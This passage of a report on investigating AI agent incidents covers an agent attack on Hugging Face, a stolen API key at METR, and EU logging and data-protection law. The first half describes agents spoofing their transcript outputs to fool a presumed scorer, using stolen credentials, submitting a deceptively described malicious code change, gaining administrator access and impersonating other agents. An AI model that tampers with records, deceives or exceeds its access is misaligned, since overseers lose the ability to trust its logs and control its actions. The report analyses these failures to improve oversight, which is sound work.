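Investigators had particular trouble with two missing fields, the time of each action and the reason each agent stopped. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times in the time available. The team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know. If each run had recorded why it ended, investigators could tell whether a person or a piece of software had interrupted the attack by accident.

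The volume was a bigger obstacle than the gaps. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At roughly three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if every transcript had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read all 1,300.

The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three researchers could check only part of it, and they list several errors they caught late. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

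A subtler error concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the attacking agent's actions. Those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code. A human auditor would probably have seen this at once, because the question was whether anyone with the authority to give permission had done so.

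GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out. They say the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without such help. A firm in the same position could at least use another developer's model for part of the work and compare the answers.

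Some results also depended heavily on how the team phrased its question. Using a narrow definition, the analysis found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates using a looser definition were around 50 percent. Readers need the definition and the model version to interpret such a figure.

### False entries in the agents' transcripts

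The agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this tampering in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the cases of tampering the team found were small, obvious tests. The preparations for tampering also appear in the transcripts, so an investigator who knows what to look for can tell where a transcript becomes unreliable. The search might have missed more skilful tampering, but the team expected that in that case they would also have found some intermediate cases.

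This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", because the false outputs were in transcripts that OpenAI itself gave the team. Both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI doesn't regard the tests as having affected anything. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and checking that report's claims was outside its remit. An independent record of the commands, made by a system the agents couldn't reach, would settle whether the logs were affected.

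The message board's records may also be unreliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until 20 July. The agents could therefore have edited or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think major changes are unlikely, because every deletion attempt they found had failed. Regular checkpoints stored outside that system would have let them test for changes instead of estimating how likely they were.

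### Conclusions that rest on the agents' own words

OpenAI and the outside team agree on most of what the agents did but differ on why. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their tasks were impossible and had found a way to calculate the expected answers. Investigators can't tell from Hugging Face's logs which explanation is right, because an agent with either aim would have downloaded material about the test.

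The team based its conclusion on the reasoning agents wrote before they acted and on their messages to one another. The same concern with the scorer appears in what many agents wrote. But an agent's stated reasons can differ from what caused its actions, and another language model had selected many of the passages the researchers read.

One way to test the explanation would have been to rerun the agents under changed conditions, such as telling them that nobody would check how they had reached their answers. The team couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but this meant outsiders could read what the model had written and couldn't test how it behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause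 investigations* (2026) reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

The board also shows that names on messages between agents are unreliable. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began signing their messages. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One of the recipients apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, which is stronger evidence of authorship than the name on the message.

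OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. It chose the dates, agreed on seven questions with the team, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how it handled the incident. A reader who commented on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The team says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. It also discloses that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

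### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's systems had recorded signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board in June |
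| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents used the package store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
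| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The people who investigated the 27 June alert correctly identified the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or its significance. They approved repairs to the store without knowing that agents were using it to cooperate. Agents had a new board running on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

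OpenAI's logs from 26 May also show agents using Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create repositories there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But if somebody had read those entries at the time and warned Hugging Face, the company would have known more than six weeks before the intrusion that agents were collecting its users' credentials.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, and it improved the monitoring knowing about this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June. A new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish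 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A stolen key at METR

METR had its own incident, which involved far less data but still went unnoticed for three weeks. METR (2026) reports that an attacker found a system METR had deployed and asked an agent there for its API key, the credential that gives access to a model provider's service. The agent revealed the key, and the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. The incident illustrates why Kasselman and colleagues want credentials kept where the model cannot access them.

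The theft could go unnoticed without anyone falsifying a log. METR explains that its staff regularly run experiments that use enormous amounts of text, and that they were used to frequent error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so there was presumably no large bill to prompt questions. Comparing each key's usage with its planned experiments every day would probably have exposed the theft much sooner.

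### What better records would have changed

| Case | Records and holder | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, as Hugging Face saw it | Platform logs and some of the agents' logs (Hugging Face) | Nothing identified the model or its operator | Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after shutting the agents out |
| Intrusion, as OpenAI saw it | Transcripts and message board (OpenAI) | No times for single actions, no reasons for stopping, some false outputs | Doubts remain about tampering and about why the attack faded |
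| Earlier break-ins at OpenAI's package store | Alerts and responders' findings (OpenAI) | Knowledge of the message board did not reach the responsible leaders | Tests resumed, and agents built a new board |
| Stolen key | Signs of heavy usage (METR) | Nobody compared usage with planned work | Three weeks of undetected use |

Better records would mainly have helped the investigators of the July intrusion. Exact times, the reason each run ended and a command log that the agents did not control would have removed much of the guesswork. These records would not have stopped the agents, because on 27 June OpenAI already had the warnings that could have done so.

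Slow disclosure accounted for less of the delay. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after it cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI went public one day after it found the connection. The longest delays came earlier, when people had alerts and usage data but misjudged them, did not pass them on or had stopped paying attention to them.

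## Legal duties to keep records and limits on keeping them

After the July intrusion, OpenAI could still read its logs from 26 May. Under a 30-day limit, it would have deleted those entries by 25 June, two weeks before the intrusion began. Keeping logs longer gives investigators more evidence, but it also leaves an organization with more personal data and trade secrets to protect. The law therefore sets both minimum and maximum retention periods.

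### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has three rules on logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. The first, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

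The other two rules concern retention. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Deployers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

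These rules probably don't cover the Norden agents. According to INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, the high-risk category consists of AI in safety-critical products and in listed sensitive areas, such as biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not a listed area. However, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification also depends on the purpose the provider specifies. An agent that also rated how well employees handled invoices could fall under employment.

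None of the three rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that relies on this exemption should keep dated records of its system's versions, since it may have to show that the design hasn't changed significantly.

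### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the article states what the logs are for but not what they must contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* likewise notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

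Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A system could therefore apparently comply by keeping a log that only its own harness writes, even though such a log can't prove that a person approved every payment. Zhao and colleagues see a similar gap under Article 14, which requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. A log of the overseers' confirmations isn't evidence of that understanding or awareness.

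Six months may also be too short for a dispute. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the July regulation gives the office five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A deployer that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows could lack the evidence to defend itself for the last four and a half years of that period.

### Standards and advice

Two unfinished standards may supply some of the missing detail. According to ISO, the international standards organization, ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for AI systems. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, explains that the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to become a harmonized standard under the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a harmonized standard in the EU's Official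 Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the rules it covers.

The draft covers how to choose events to log, what deployers should monitor, and what the instructions for use should contain. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Serbian standards body's record of the draft, describes it as primarily for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft may therefore be less useful to a firm that only uses an agent than to the firm's supplier.

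Neither standard was final in June, when Smith (2026) reviewed them in *Two standards, one architecture*. The standards seller iTeh gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). That would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant drafts, neither of which creates a legal duty. NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves complete systems for later. Zhao and colleagues point out that it therefore has no defined field for an approval gate, which would be the most important control to document in the Norden case. NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies.

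Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Their report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. The report compares governance in several jurisdictions, describes industry practice, and notes that the evidence behind the principles varies considerably in maturity.

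The table gives the status of each document in early October 2026. The entries for the standards and NIST drafts rely on Zhao and colleagues, who checked the records in September.

| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft standard | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft standard | Under approval |
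| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft advice | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft advice | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| Companion report to the Singapore Consensus | Advice | Published July 2026 |

### Personal data, secrets and employees' conduct

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organizations may keep about identifiable people. They need a specific purpose for the data, may collect only what that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymize the data when they no longer need it. The GDPR already applies, unlike the AI Act's logging rules, and it covers any agent whose logs contain personal data.

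The Norden records contain quite a lot of personal data. The invoice email names Norden's accountant, each action record identifies the employee the agents worked for, and M-17 came from a finance manager's message. The records also contain business secrets, such as Norden's prices and whatever the purchasing agent had read about other suppliers.

The records also show how people work. From the approval log, someone could calculate how long the finance manager spends on each invoice and how late she works. Auditors may need this information to check whether managers read what they approve. The firm should tell its managers in advance that the data may be used this way, and it should not later use the same data to set their bonuses. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

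Minimization, the data-protection principle of keeping as little data as possible, conflicts with the needs of auditors. One missing field can make a verdict impossible to reach, so a cautious engineer would record everything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an independent record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. To check the Norden payment against the spending policy, an auditor needs the payee's account, the invoice number, the amount, the time, the approval and the policy version, but not the accountant's email.

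The firm may still need the email to find out why the agents went wrong, because it was part of a model's input. The firm can therefore keep the short, structured records available for years, while storing the full inputs and messages separately with restricted access and deleting them much sooner.

Access can follow the same division. An engineer looking for a fault may need the payment agent's inputs from one morning but not the managers' names in the approval log, which software can replace with codes. An auditor may need those names but not other suppliers' prices. The firm should log every time someone opens the restricted store, since anyone who can read all the agents' inputs can learn more about the business than most employees know.

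### Erasing content from an append-only log

Suppose Norden's accountant changes jobs and asks the firm to erase her data. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure, except for data the firm must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The firm could keep the invoice with her name on it for as long as accounting law requires. But it would have to erase her email from the stored model input once it had no remaining purpose for keeping it.

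If the hash chain covers the email itself, the firm has a problem. An auditor needs the complete text of an entry to recalculate its hash, so erasing the email would make the entry fail the check. The solution is to keep the content outside the log from the start:

1. The harness generates a random value *r*, called a salt, for each piece of content.
2. It calculates the hash *c* = *H*(*r*, *content*).
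3. It writes *c* in the log, with the entry's number, type and time. The hash chain covers these fields only.
4. It encrypts *r* and the content together with a key *k*, which it uses for no other record, and puts the result in the restricted store.

An auditor checks the email by decrypting it, recalculating *c* and comparing the result with the log. The firm erases the email by destroying *k* and deleting the encrypted copy. The chain still passes every check because *c* has not changed, but the auditor can no longer recover the email's content.

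A firm with something to hide could also benefit from that loss. Each erasure should therefore have its own log entry, giving the item's number, the date, the rule that required the erasure and the person who authorized it. An auditor can then tell a scheduled erasure from one made the day after Norden complained.

### Why a hash can remain personal data

Someone could recover a short text from its hash by guessing the text, as with the deleted M-17. If the log contained a plain hash of the finance manager's name, anyone with a list of the firm's 800 employees could hash every name in well under a second and find the match. The Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warn about such guessing in a joint 2019 paper on hashing. Hashes of account numbers and email addresses have the same weakness.

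Plain hashes also link records, because the same name always gives the same hash. A reader who didn't know the approver's name could still see that one person approved 300 invoices and refused two. Comparing those records with a holiday calendar might be enough to identify that person.

The salt prevents both if it stays secret and differs for each record. An outsider can't check a guess without *r*, and two records about the same person have different hashes. But the firm has *r* and the content, so the hash is still personal data for the firm until it destroys *r* and the content. Even then, the time and the task identifier next to the hash may identify someone.

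The hash may not be personal data for an outside party. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the identifying details removed is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. A timestamping service that receives only a checkpoint probably has no such means.

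Blockchains raise the same conflict, because participants can't simply delete old entries. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, recommends against storing readable personal data on a blockchain. These guidelines and the 2019 paper are advice on applying the law, and a court could interpret the law differently. A firm that sends receipts to a public log should publish only salted or encrypted values, since it won't be able to withdraw them.

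### Destroying encryption keys

The main advantage of destroying a key is that it also works on backups. The encrypted email may exist in twenty nightly copies, some on disks in another building. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, so the firm doesn't have to find and edit them.

This works only if no copy of the key survives. A backup of the key store would undo the erasure, so the firm should keep that backup only briefly. The method also fails if somebody saved the decrypted email elsewhere, for example in a debugging file or an agent's memory. Encryption that is secure now may not be secure in thirty years, so the firm should still delete the encrypted copies as its backups expire.

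The firm also has to decide how much each key covers. If one key protected all the invoices from March, deleting it to erase the accountant's email would also destroy the evidence on every other supplier. One key for each person is also a problem, because a single email may concern three people. A key for each record avoids both problems, but the firm then needs an index showing which records mention whom, and that index is also personal data.

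### A retention schedule for the Norden invoice

The following schedule assumes that national law requires the firm to keep accounting records for seven years and gives suppliers three years to bring a claim, though actual periods differ between countries. It also assumes that the firm audits its agents every quarter.

| Record | How long the firm keeps it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, bank confirmation, approval and grant | 7 years | Accounting law |
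| Action record, decision record and handoff receipt, without free text | 3 years | Possible claims about the payment |
| Agents' full inputs and outputs, including the handoff message | 6 months | Finding the cause of a fault |
| Each version of M-17, its source passage and the retrieval log | 3 years after an agent last used that version | Explaining payments that relied on it |
| Policy texts, gateway rules, prompts and manifests | As long as any record that refers to them | Interpreting those records |
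| Log hashes, checkpoints and public keys | As long as any record they help to verify | Detecting changes |

The firm keeps full inputs for six months, which matches the AI Act's minimum, although that minimum probably doesn't bind this firm. Six months is long enough because the audits are quarterly. A payment is at most about three months old when an audit begins, which leaves about three months to examine it. If the firm audited once a year, it would have deleted the inputs for the first half of the year before the auditor arrived.

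For memory entries, when the retention period starts matters more than how long it lasts. If the firm kept M-17 for six months from the day the agent wrote it, the text would be deleted on 3 August, even if the agent were still using it. Counting from the last use avoids this. The firm has to keep the source passage as long as the entry, or a reviewer would have the entry without the evidence for it. The firm can replace the finance manager's name in that passage with her role.

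Policy texts usually contain little personal data and take almost no space, so there is little reason to delete them early. For example, the firm needs version 3 of the spending policy for as long as it keeps records of the payments the gateway allowed under it, including those after 10 March.

### When another company holds the copy

The model's provider may hold the strongest evidence of what a model received. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger only because the provider still had its own copy of every call. If the provider of the purchasing agent's model deletes such copies after 30 days, its record of the Norden handoff disappears on 11 April. If Norden then disputes the payment on 20 April, the firm has only its own account of what the model wrote.

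The firm can reduce this risk by comparing its log with the provider's every week and saving the result. A saved comparison is weaker evidence than the provider's copy because the firm made it, but an outside auditor could perform it or the provider could sign it. Some firms choose a contract under which the provider keeps nothing. This protects their trade secrets but leaves them without the outside copy, so they should have another independent record first.

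Once a dispute seems likely, the firm should suspend its schedule for the records involved, which lawyers call a legal hold. In the Norden case, the hold would start on 13 March, when the firm found the old limit in M-17. It has to cover the keys as well as the files. Otherwise, software could destroy *k* on the usual date and leave the email unreadable. The firm should also ask the model provider, the bank and any vendor to keep their copies, because its own hold has no effect on their systems.

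A court can force a provider to keep data longer than it wants to. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removes such conversations within 30 days. OpenAI said the order did not affect its enterprise customers or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. Its duty to keep new data under the order ended in September 2025. A firm that uses an outside model therefore can't treat the provider's stated retention period as a guarantee of how long data will exist.

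European regulators will have a similar power. Under the July regulation, the AI Office may order operators it supervises to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance, and it can fine those that disobey. Such an order can't restore logs the operator has already deleted.
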